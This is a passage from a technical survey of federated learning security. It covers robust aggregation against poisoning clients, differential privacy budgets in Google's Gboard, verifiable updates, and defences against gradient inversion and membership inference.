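Krum picks the update with the lowest score, so the new model uses only update 4 and ignores the other four. A variant called Multi-Krum repeats the selection and averages the chosen updates.

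A more recent rule, CAF, comes from *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*. It needs only an upper limit f on the number of hostile clients, here 1, and works like this:

1. Give every update a weight of 1. The average is 10 and the variance is 114.
2. Reduce each weight in proportion to the update's squared distance from the average. The furthest update, 31, drops to zero, while the others keep weights between 0.85 and 0.99.
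3. Recalculate. The weighted average is now 4.86 and the variance 4.7.
4. Reduce the weights again. This time 8 is furthest away and drops to zero, and the total weight falls to 1.9.
5. Stop, because the total is below n − 2f = 3, and return the average that had the smallest variance, 4.86.

With many weights, CAF measures distance along the direction in which the updates vary most.

All three rules handle 31 easily because it is so far from the rest. If the hostile client had sent 4.5, its Krum score of 0.5 would have been the lowest, and Krum would have selected it. This does no harm for a single weight, but shifting each of a million weights by 0.01 produces a total shift of length 10. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* warns that such rules often tolerate only a limited number of malicious clients and may not withstand several types of poisoning.

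### A filter against the generative attack

Researchers designed most robust rules to protect a model's accuracy. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Federated Learning Mitigates Client-side Training Data Distribution Inference Attacks*, designed one to protect the other clients' data. Their rule, InferGuard, first computes the median g_med for every weight. It then accepts client i's update g_i only if

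‖g_i − g_med‖ ≤ λ · ‖g_med‖

and averages the accepted updates. In the example above, the median is 5. With λ = 2, the server accepts anything within 10 of it, which keeps the four honest updates and gives their exact average, 4.75.

They tested it against the attack by Hitaj and colleagues, with one malicious client among ten. On most datasets, the attack began in round 50 of 300. On MNIST, Multi-Krum accepted the attacker's update in almost every round, while InferGuard accepted none once the attack had begun. The table gives the structural similarity (SSIM) between generated and real images, so lower values mean better protection:

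| Dataset | No defence | Multi-Krum | Median | Differential privacy | InferGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.53 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| AT&T (faces) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

Of the defences the paper compares, only compressing the updates did better than InferGuard, and only on SVHN. The differential privacy results are weak evidence about noise in general, because the paper gives neither a privacy budget nor a noise level.

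InferGuard did less well on other measures. Pixel accuracy on MNIST was almost the same with and without it, and on the faces, the attacker's images were slightly closer to the real ones by LPIPS with InferGuard than without it. Xu and colleagues also chose a different λ for each dataset, from 1.2 to 3.0. When the attacker kept its changes small to get past the filter, the SSIM on MNIST was 0.48, barely below the 0.50 without a defence.

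Even a perfect filter would keep the fake class out of the global model, but the attacker could still train its generator on every model it receives.

Newer defences try to limit the effect of hostile updates that don't stand out. *CARVY-FL* (Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) divides the clients into groups, trains one model per group and takes a vote among their predictions. A malicious client can corrupt only its own group's vote. If eight of nine models classify an image correctly, three malicious clients can at worst reduce the result to five votes against four. Mixing clients with different kinds of data in each group allowed the method to tolerate nearly twice as many malicious clients as random grouping did.

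Voting has mixed effects on privacy. A malicious client can follow only its own group's model during training, but that model averages over fewer clients, so each client in the group is more exposed.

Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *When Clients Are Orchestrated*, found that coordinated malicious clients can evade several existing filters. Their defence compares each client's update with a prediction based on its earlier updates. It restored accuracy on simple image tasks to over 90% after an attack, but it cannot detect a client that has only ever observed. Neither group measured whether its defence makes reconstruction harder.

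### When a filter may help the attacker

Yue and colleagues report that robust aggregation can make reconstruction easier. Using the same ten-client set-up as in their noise tests, they compared a plain average with four robust rules: Krum, the median, DnC and FreqFed. DnC removes updates that stand out along the main direction of variation, and FreqFed groups similar updates and keeps the largest group.

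When the attacker only observed, reconstruction errors were lower with robust aggregation than without, and the results were similar when it used backdoor poisoning. Against sign reversal, the median helped on Fashion-MNIST, raising the reconstruction error and improving the model's accuracy from 45.6% to 60.4%. DnC improved accuracy to 60.9% but could still leave the attacker with a lower reconstruction error than no defence.

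They then added local noise with σ = 3. Against sign reversal on Fashion-MNIST, this raised the reconstruction error under DnC and the median. But Krum with noise gave lower reconstruction errors than no defence under both kinds of poisoning and on both datasets. It also reduced the model's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST under backdoor poisoning from 58.9% to 17.6%.

Yue and colleagues' proposed explanation is that a filter leaves fewer updates in the average, so each remaining client's update is less diluted. Krum is the extreme case because it passes on only one client's update, computed from at most 500 images, while a plain average over ten clients mixes up to 5,000. They also suggest that robust rules slow training and keep the model in a state that leaks more. With a passive attacker, Krum reduced accuracy on MNIST from 82.0% to 59.2%.

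Local noise also protects a client less when its upload is averaged with fewer others. Averaging ten uploads cuts one client's signal-to-noise ratio to about a third. If Krum selects only that client's upload instead, the client loses this extra protection, though the upload's privacy guarantee still holds.

Less dilution is a plausible explanation for the lower error, but the experiments don't establish it. The attack searches for images from all ten clients, while Krum's update contains information about only one client's images from that round. If the reported error is an average over all ten clients, less dilution doesn't readily explain why it fell. Measuring the error separately for the selected client would be a better test. The doubts about the errors in the noise tests also apply here.

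### Why noise and filters get in each other's way

A filter looks for updates that differ from the rest, which is harder when noise makes all of them differ. With local noise at C = 1 and z = 1 in a model with a million weights, honest updates have length at most 1 before noise, but any two uploads are about 1,414 apart after it. If a hostile client shifts its upload by 50, its distance from the others grows by only about 0.9. Krum would probably not detect this, because distances between honest uploads already vary by about that much.

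A trusted server can inspect and filter the updates before adding noise. The difficulty is adding enough noise to hide the sensitivity, which is the largest change that replacing one honest client's data could make to the filtered result. If the honest client in the example sends 8 instead of 5, the plain average rises by 0.6, but the median jumps from 5 to 8. Krum can be even more sensitive, because a change in one update may lead it to select a different client. The result can then move by up to 2C however many clients take part, whereas a plain average over 1,000 clients moves by at most 0.002C.

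A trimmed mean is much less sensitive. For each weight, the server drops the f highest and f lowest values and averages the rest. Of the five updates in the example, it keeps 4, 5 and 8, which average 5.67. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* proves a limit on this rule's sensitivity. With 1,000 clients, 250 of them hostile, the trimmed mean requires only about 2.2 times as much noise as a plain average. The paper's method also blends each update with the previous noised result before trimming, which reduces how much one client can change the result in any round.

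In the paper's tests with those numbers, only two of the robust rules combined with this method still produced useful models under user-level privacy: the trimmed mean and centred clipping, which limits how far an update can pull the result. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) also combines trimming with noise, for banks and hospitals, and recalculates the sensitivity to get a valid guarantee. A system that switches from a plain average to Krum or the median but keeps the same noise level may leak more than its stated ε allows.

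Secure aggregation conflicts with filtering more directly, because the server can't compute a median or a Krum score from the sum of the updates. Clients and servers could compute a robust rule on encrypted updates, but sorting and comparing encrypted numbers takes far more computation than adding them.

### What privacy and robustness cost together

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, proved how much accuracy a system must give up if it wants both. They assumed a curious server, so each client adds its own noise to protect its records. Suppose n clients hold m records each, up to f clients are hostile, and the model has d weights. Apart from constants and logarithms, and under some conditions on ε and δ, no method can guarantee an error below

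d / (ε² · n · m²) + (f/n) · 1 / (ε² · m²) + (f/n) · G²

The first term is the error that privacy alone adds. The middle term is the extra error from requiring both privacy and robustness. The last term is the error that robustness alone adds, and it grows with G, a measure of how much the honest clients' data differ. If one hospital's patients are unusual, for example, the server can't be sure whether that hospital's update is hostile.

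That extra error is f/d times the error from privacy, where f is the number of hostile clients and d is the number of weights. It is negligible for ten hostile clients and a model with a million weights, but only with a good aggregation rule. With the median, the best known bound on the extra error is d times larger, so ten hostile clients could make it ten times the error from privacy.

Allouah and colleagues matched their lower bound with a rule called SMEA, which searches for the group of n − f updates whose largest variance in any direction is smallest. SMEA has to examine every possible group of that size, and there are about 17 trillion when ten of 100 clients are hostile.

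CAF, the rule from the five-update example, removed this obstacle because it needs at most 2f passes. It can be combined with noise that pairs of clients share, to protect each client's whole dataset from a curious server. For 100 clients with five hostile ones, the main part of the error is then about six times as large as with a trusted server, compared with 100 times for ordinary local noise. In tests, accuracy matched that of a trusted server with no attackers, at 83% on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST. However, the user-level privacy budgets were ε = 27.8 and 39.6 for only 30 rounds, and budgets that large guarantee very little privacy.

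Many proofs assume that no gradient exceeds a fixed length, which isn't true even for simple quadratic functions. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026) proved in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* that training with local noise converges to within a limited error without this assumption. They also point out that one earlier method's stated error is lower than the known minimum, which they attribute to an unrealistic assumption about how similar the clients are.

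Results for the trimmed mean are more encouraging when the server is trusted and privacy is user-level. If a tenth of the clients are hostile, the lower bound on the error added by privacy rises by only about a third, ignoring constant factors. The trimmed mean comes close to this bound when the training loss has a single minimum, which is not the case for neural networks.

### Checking updates the server cannot see

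If secure aggregation hides the updates, the server can ask each client to prove that its update stays within a limit. The client commits to its update and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed numbers satisfy the limit. According to *OPA* (2024), which presents a secure aggregation protocol, systems typically check either the length of the whole update (its L2 norm) or the size of its largest entry (its L∞ norm).

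*RoFL* (2021) offers both checks, but they take a lot of computation. For an update with 262,000 weights, the server needed 19 to 20 seconds per client to verify the proofs and add up the commitments. At that rate, 1,000 clients would take more than five hours per round. RoFL can also check a random sample of the weights. If an attack must exceed the limit in at least 0.5% of the update's weights to succeed, checking about 3,700 weights would miss it less than once in 100 million attempts.

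*PRECAD* (2021) avoids such proofs by splitting each update between two servers, which together check that the client clipped it to the bound C but learn nothing else about it. ELSA also uses two servers, while ACORN uses one and adds norm proofs to secure aggregation. *Armadillo* (2025) also uses one server and supports proofs of both norms. In one version of *OPA*, clients send only zeros and ones and prove that they did, so each client has one vote per weight.

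*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients scale their updates to a standard length and commit to the original length separately. It also suggests signatures that reveal when one client submits twice in a round, without revealing which client. The signatures stop a client from evading the limit by sending many small updates, but an attacker with several registered identities could still send one from each.

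A limit on length doesn't restrict the direction of an update. Suppose the five clients from the example must keep their updates between −8 and 8. The hostile client can no longer send 31, but it can send −8, which lowers the average from 4.75 to 2.2. A gradient with its sign reversed is as long as the honest one, so the limit allows it too. With 100 clients and a limit of 1, an attacker can move the average by at most 0.01 per round, but over 100 rounds in the same direction, the total shift can reach 1.

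These limits slow the attacker's steering but don't change what the attacker can learn from a given global update. Honest clients' differential privacy guarantees don't depend on these limits.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) mentions more ambitious proofs, which show that a client carried out a training step correctly. These would detect a client that sends random numbers or reverses its gradient. They wouldn't detect the attack by Hitaj and colleagues, in which the attacker trains correctly on generated images with a false label, because a proof of correct training doesn't show that the labels are true.

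## Protecting whole users, cleaning data and withholding the model

A malicious client that gets past every filter can still learn about other clients only from the models it receives. To limit what it learns, developers can add enough noise to mask the contribution of all the data on any one phone, delete sensitive text before training, or withhold the model from clients until training ends.

### What it costs to hide a whole client

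The usual way to protect whole users is DP-FedAvg, which clips each client's entire update and adds noise to the sum. Geyer, Klein and Nabi (2017) proposed nearly the same method in *Differentially Private Federated Learning*, at the same time as McMahan and colleagues. Geyer's group wanted to hide from the other participants whether a particular client had taken part.

The noise on the sum doesn't depend on the number of clients, but the server divides the sum by that number. For C = 1, z = 1 and a model with a million weights, this gives:

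| | 10 clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per weight in the sum | 1 | 1 |
| Noise per weight in the average | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| One client's largest contribution to the average | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Total length of the noise in the average | 100 | 0.1 |
| Largest possible length of the average update | 1 | 1 |

A single client is equally well hidden in both groups, because its contribution shrinks along with the noise. But for ten hospitals, the noise is 100 times as long as the strongest update they could agree on, while for 10,000 phones it is a tenth as long. To bring their noise down to the phones' level, the hospitals would need z = 0.001, which gives an ε above 500,000 for a single round. Phones also have the advantage of each taking part in only a few rounds, whereas a hospital usually takes part in all of them.

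Geyer and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ε = 8. Each client held 600 images, mostly of two digits, and training stopped when the budget ran out:

| Clients | δ | Rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.001 | 11 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 54 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 0.000001 | 412 | 96% |
| 100, without noise | – | 380 | 97% |

The larger groups reused the same images, so their advantage didn't come from more varied data. The smallest group also had the weakest guarantee, because its δ was the largest. Geyer and colleagues suggested that several hundred hospitals could train a model this way, since 78% accuracy is far better than a client with images of only two digits could achieve alone. They set the clipping bound to the median length of the updates. They computed that median without noise, which they acknowledged was strictly speaking a violation of privacy.

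With enough users, a model can have stronger privacy without losing accuracy. McMahan and colleagues trained a language model with ε = 4.6 on data from 763,430 users, and calculated that the same training run would give ε = 1.2 with 100 million users.

### Noise that cancels in later rounds

After 100 rounds, the model contains the noise from all 100. The tree that Kairouz and colleagues used in DP-FTRL reduces this build-up, and later methods, called matrix mechanisms, reduce it further by subtracting part of the earlier noise in each new round. In a simple version, the server draws fresh noise Z_t in round t and adds

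Z_t − 0.9 · Z_{t−1}

Over T rounds most of this cancels, and the model contains only

Z_T + 0.1 · (Z_1 + … + Z_{T−1})

An attacker can add up the global updates and cancel the noise in the same way, so each draw has to be larger. For a client that takes part once, the draws need 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, times the variance of independent noise to give the same guarantee. After 100 rounds, the noise in the model has a variance of about 10.5 units instead of 100, so its standard deviation is about a third as large. But each global update has about three times as much noise as it would with independent draws. This makes a single update harder to invert, and a client that combines all the updates still gains no more than the guarantee allows.

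*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) describes the general form. The server releases X + C⁻¹Z, where each row of X is one round's summed update, each row of Z is independent noise, and the matrix C determines how much noise from earlier rounds the server subtracts. If C is the identity matrix, the noise is independent in every round.

In one of Google's models, replacing the tree with a matrix mechanism lowered ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged. The matrix mechanism has to store hundreds or thousands of earlier noise vectors, each as long as the model. BLT, the newer method in the 2024 paper, needs only about four running totals.

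The guarantee also depends on how often a client takes part and how many rounds separate its contributions. Google enforces this gap with a timer on each phone that keeps it out of training for, say, three days after it has contributed. A hostile phone could ignore its timer, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* that this would not weaken the guarantee for any phone that follows the rules.

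### Privacy budgets in Google's keyboard

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, is the best-documented deployment of this method. According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), Google deployed its first production model with a formal privacy guarantee in February 2022, to predict the next word for users in Spain. The guarantee protects all the data on one device as a single unit, and users have to trust the server to add the noise. Google usually states the privacy budget as ρ, the parameter of zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP).

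The table below gives the privacy budgets of several models. The last two columns give upper limits on an attacker's chance of guessing a random secret in one try, using the bound by Balle and colleagues for a given ρ. These limits apply to a secret that is on only one phone, no matter how often the phone's owner has typed it.

| Model | ρ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Four-digit PIN | Six-digit code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
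| Blind guess | – | – | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Spanish (Spain), 2022 | 0.81 | 8.9 | 1.0% | 0.04% |
| Portuguese (Portugal), 2023 | 1.86 | 13.69 | 6.1% | 0.4% |
| English (US), 2023 | 0.25 | 4.49 | 0.16% | 0.003% |
| Portuguese (Brazil), 2024 | 0.014 | 0.98 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
| English, production model before the 2026 test | 0.641 | about 7.5 | 0.7% | 0.02% |
| English, 2026 test | 0.215 | about 4.1 | 0.13% | 0.003% |

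For the 2022 Spanish model, the simpler bound e^ε/m would allow a 73% chance of guessing the PIN.

The weakest guarantee is for Portugal, where Google estimated a population of 830,000 phones. With 6,500 phones in each round, some had to take part up to eight times. The population in Brazil is about 16.6 million phones. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that Google got below ε = 1 there by using more than 12,000 phones per round and letting each take part at most twice in 2,000 rounds.

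Copies on other phones still weaken the protection. For a four-digit door code that appears on five phones, ρ is 25 times as large. The guarantee for the 2022 Spanish model then puts no limit on the chance of guessing the code, while the guarantee for the Brazilian model still limits it to 0.26%.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues state that the guarantee covers every intermediate model sent to phones during training. It doesn't account for privacy lost in tuning the training settings or choosing the final model. A person with two participating phones has weaker protection than the stated budget implies.

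By July 2025, all Gboard production models trained on user data had such guarantees (Xu and Zhang, 2025, *Synthetic and federated*). Apple also trains models on users' devices, for example to predict which app someone wants (Ji, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, 2025, *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application*). Google discloses more detail than is typical. *Differential Privacy Configurations Comparative Analysis* (2025) found that ε varies more widely in industry than in research, and that companies disclose too little about their settings.

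### A test on genetic data

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited researchers to attack federated models trained on genetic data, some without differential privacy and others with it at two stated privacy budgets. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (de Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that did best against the unprotected models and those with the larger budget.

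The attacker was the server, colluding with one of four clients. It could query each client's own model, whereas a malicious client acting alone would see only the average. The models predicted the seed colour of soybean plants from 125,767 gene variants. The noise protected individual records. For each of 73 records, the attacker tried to identify which client, if any, had trained on it by combining the outputs of seven simpler attacks with the model's error on the record.

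| | No privacy | ε = 200 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records assigned correctly (about 26% by chance) | 53% | 38% | 25% |
| Training records detected with at most 1% false alarms | 6 of 13 | 4 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Model accuracy in a separate simulation | about 93% | 80–85% | 16–47% |

The second row comes from the colluding client's data, the only data for which the attacker knew all the answers. The leak at ε = 200 is unsurprising because a privacy budget that large guarantees almost nothing. However, a simpler attack that used only the model's error found none of the 13 records at that setting, so a defence can look safe merely because the attack was weak.

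The result at ε = 10 gives limited reassurance. An attack that detects 20% of training records would miss all 13 in about one test in 18. In the simulation, which used a more realistic training schedule, models at ε = 10 also failed to learn the task, so they may have contained little information to leak. Gboard's models work well at similar privacy budgets because millions of phones share the noise, whereas four clients with few records and over 100,000 variables are close to the hardest case.

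### Removing duplicates and personal details

Cleaning the data can help protect repeated secrets, which noise protects least. Under record-level privacy, a client that deletes all but one of 50 messages containing a password lowers the password's effective privacy budget from 50ε to ε. Under user-level privacy, deleting copies on the same phone doesn't improve the guarantee, though the model may memorise less.

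Exact matching finds forwarded emails and pasted text, but it misses a secret that someone has worded in two different ways, such as "the door code is 4821" and "use 4821 for the door".

Filters for personal details search for the secret itself and work best when it has a fixed form. Card numbers, for example, contain a check digit that helps distinguish them from other 16-digit numbers. Filters do worse with a diagnosis described in everyday words or a nickname only friends would recognise. Rashid and colleagues' search patterns missed about half of the sensitive passages.

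When an attacker targets a secret by its form, honest clients can use the same knowledge to delete it from their data. Al Mamun and colleagues' attack, for example, required knowing what a US Social Security number looks like. Deleting secrets by their form doesn't help against an attacker who knows only the words that usually come before the secret.

Cleaning and noise complement each other. Suppose a secret occurs in ten messages, each protected at ε = 2, and a filter catches each copy with a probability of 90%. If the filter's mistakes are independent, there is a 74% chance that at most one copy remains, which reduces the secret's effective budget from 20 to at most 2. In practice, the mistakes tend to be correlated. For example, if the secret is a foreign phone number and the filter doesn't recognise the format, it will miss all ten copies.

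Each client can clean its own data without affecting the privacy guarantee. Removing duplicates across clients is riskier. If the system deletes every sentence that occurs on more than one client, a malicious client can submit a guess at a victim's sentence. If the guess is right, the victim's copy is deleted and the victim's update changes. Removing duplicates this way also invalidates the privacy calculation, because one person joining can change many other people's updates as well as adding their own.

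Developers can also reduce how much they need to learn from private text. According to Xu and Zhang's 2025 article, Google first trains its keyboard models on conversations written by large language models without access to user data. This improved next-word accuracy by 22.8%, in relative terms, over starting from web text. Google still trains on real messages with differential privacy because doing so improved the models significantly. It also runs software at several stages to detect personal details.

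### Keeping the model from clients

Most attacks by clients rely on seeing the model in many rounds. In ordinary federated learning, the server can't withhold the model, because a client needs the current version to compute its update.

One solution is to train on encrypted weights. In POSEIDON, which researchers in Switzerland presented in 2020, each client holds a share of the decryption key and computes its updates without being able to read the model. Decrypting the model requires every client's cooperation. Ten clients trained a three-layer network on MNIST in under two hours, a task that takes minutes at most without encryption. A later system, RHODE, extended the approach to recurrent networks. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, call the overhead of such cryptography prohibitive for large networks.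 POSEIDON's security proof also assumes that clients follow the protocol, so it doesn't cover a client that alters its updates.

Trusted hardware is much faster. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's new system for training Gboard models. Each phone encrypts its training data and uploads it once. All training then takes place on servers, inside protected processors that release the decryption keys only to programs Google has listed in a public log. Outsiders can read the training program and check how much noise it adds.

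This removes much of what a malicious client could do. The client no longer receives a model in every round, so it can't compute global updates or adapt to them. It also can't upload arbitrary updates. It can still upload false training data, but only once, before training begins.

The new system also needs less noise for the same privacy guarantee. It collected data from 17.8 million phones for a Japanese model in about six days, while the old system had used 8.5 million in 38 days. Because all the data are available from the start, the new system can space each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model trained for 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of contributions per phone from eight to three. To reach ρ = 0.232, the new system needed a noise multiplier of 5.16, while the old one needed 9.54. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model with a third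 of the old ρ performed as well as the production model on the main measures of typing.

In exchange, users have to trust the processors and let their encrypted messages leave their phones. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limitations. So far, they have used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights.

A simpler option is to release fewer intermediate models. Suppose a victim takes part in one of 100 rounds with independent noise. A client that sees every model faces the noise from one round, while a client that sees only the last model faces the combined noise from all 100, which is ten times as large. With the correlated noise from the earlier example, the advantage is only about threefold, because most of the noise has cancelled by the end. Other clients' later updates also depend on the victim's contribution and may carry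 information about it into the final model. The standard accounting therefore gives the same guarantee whether or not intermediate models are hidden, although Hayes and colleagues found that, at large ε, attacks on the final model alone did far worse.

Neither encryption nor hardware limits what the finished model reveals. Once clients receive it, an attacker that uploaded poisoned data beforehand is in the same position as the attacker in *Truth Serum*, whose poisoned copies made training records much easier to detect. Keeping the finished model on a server and only answering queries would not have stopped that attack, because the attacker only needed to query the model. Google's training program therefore also adds noise inside the hardware.

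### New defences against gradient inversion

Two defences from 2026 try to prevent gradient inversion without the drawbacks of differential privacy. Both are designed to stop an attacker who sees one client's upload, and neither offers a guarantee against a client that adapts to the defence.

Guo, Huang and colleagues propose HyperFL++, in which clients share a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. Each client feeds a private vector into the hypernetwork to generate most of its image model, and keeps the model's last layers private. The server averages only the hypernetworks and sends the result back. This design is meant to break the "direct connection" between the shared weights and the data.

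The connection remains, though it is less direct. Suppose the hypernetwork's last step multiplies a private vector u by a matrix of shared weights. If g is the ordinary gradient for the weights it generates, the gradient for row r of the matrix is u_r · g. Every row of the matrix's gradient is therefore a scaled copy of g, so an attacker who sees one client's gradient learns the direction of g without knowing u. HyperFL++ also compresses the matrix, which gives the attacker fewer numbers to work with, and the private last layers add more unknowns to the search. A malicious client sees only an average, which is a further disadvantage. These obstacles make inversion harder but don't limit what a better attack could recover.

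*A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) introduces NODE, a method that adds noise only at right angles to the gradient. The noised gradient always forms the same angle with the true one, so training still moves in a useful direction. The noise also shrinks as the gradients do, which lets the model converge more accurately than with ordinary Gaussian noise.

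The defence's safety condition requires any input that would exactly reproduce the noised gradient to be far from the real input. But an attacker who knows about the defence can ignore exact matches and look for an input whose gradient forms the known angle with the noised gradient. Many inputs do, so the angle isn't enough to reconstruct an unknown image. It is an excellent test of a known candidate, though, because the noise is zero in the one direction the attacker needs to check. For the same reason, the method has no meaningful differential privacy guarantee.

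A malicious client could apply a version of this test to the average. Suppose 100 clients have gradients of equal length in a model with a million weights, NODE keeps the cosine similarity at 0.1, and the candidate accounts for the victim's whole gradient. Each client's noise is then about ten times as long as its gradient but spread over a million directions, so the noise from the other 99 clients has a standard deviation of only about a tenth of the signal in the candidate's direction. If the gradients are otherwise unrelated, the candidate stands out by ten standard deviations after one round, compared with at most one under user-level differential privacy at z = 1.
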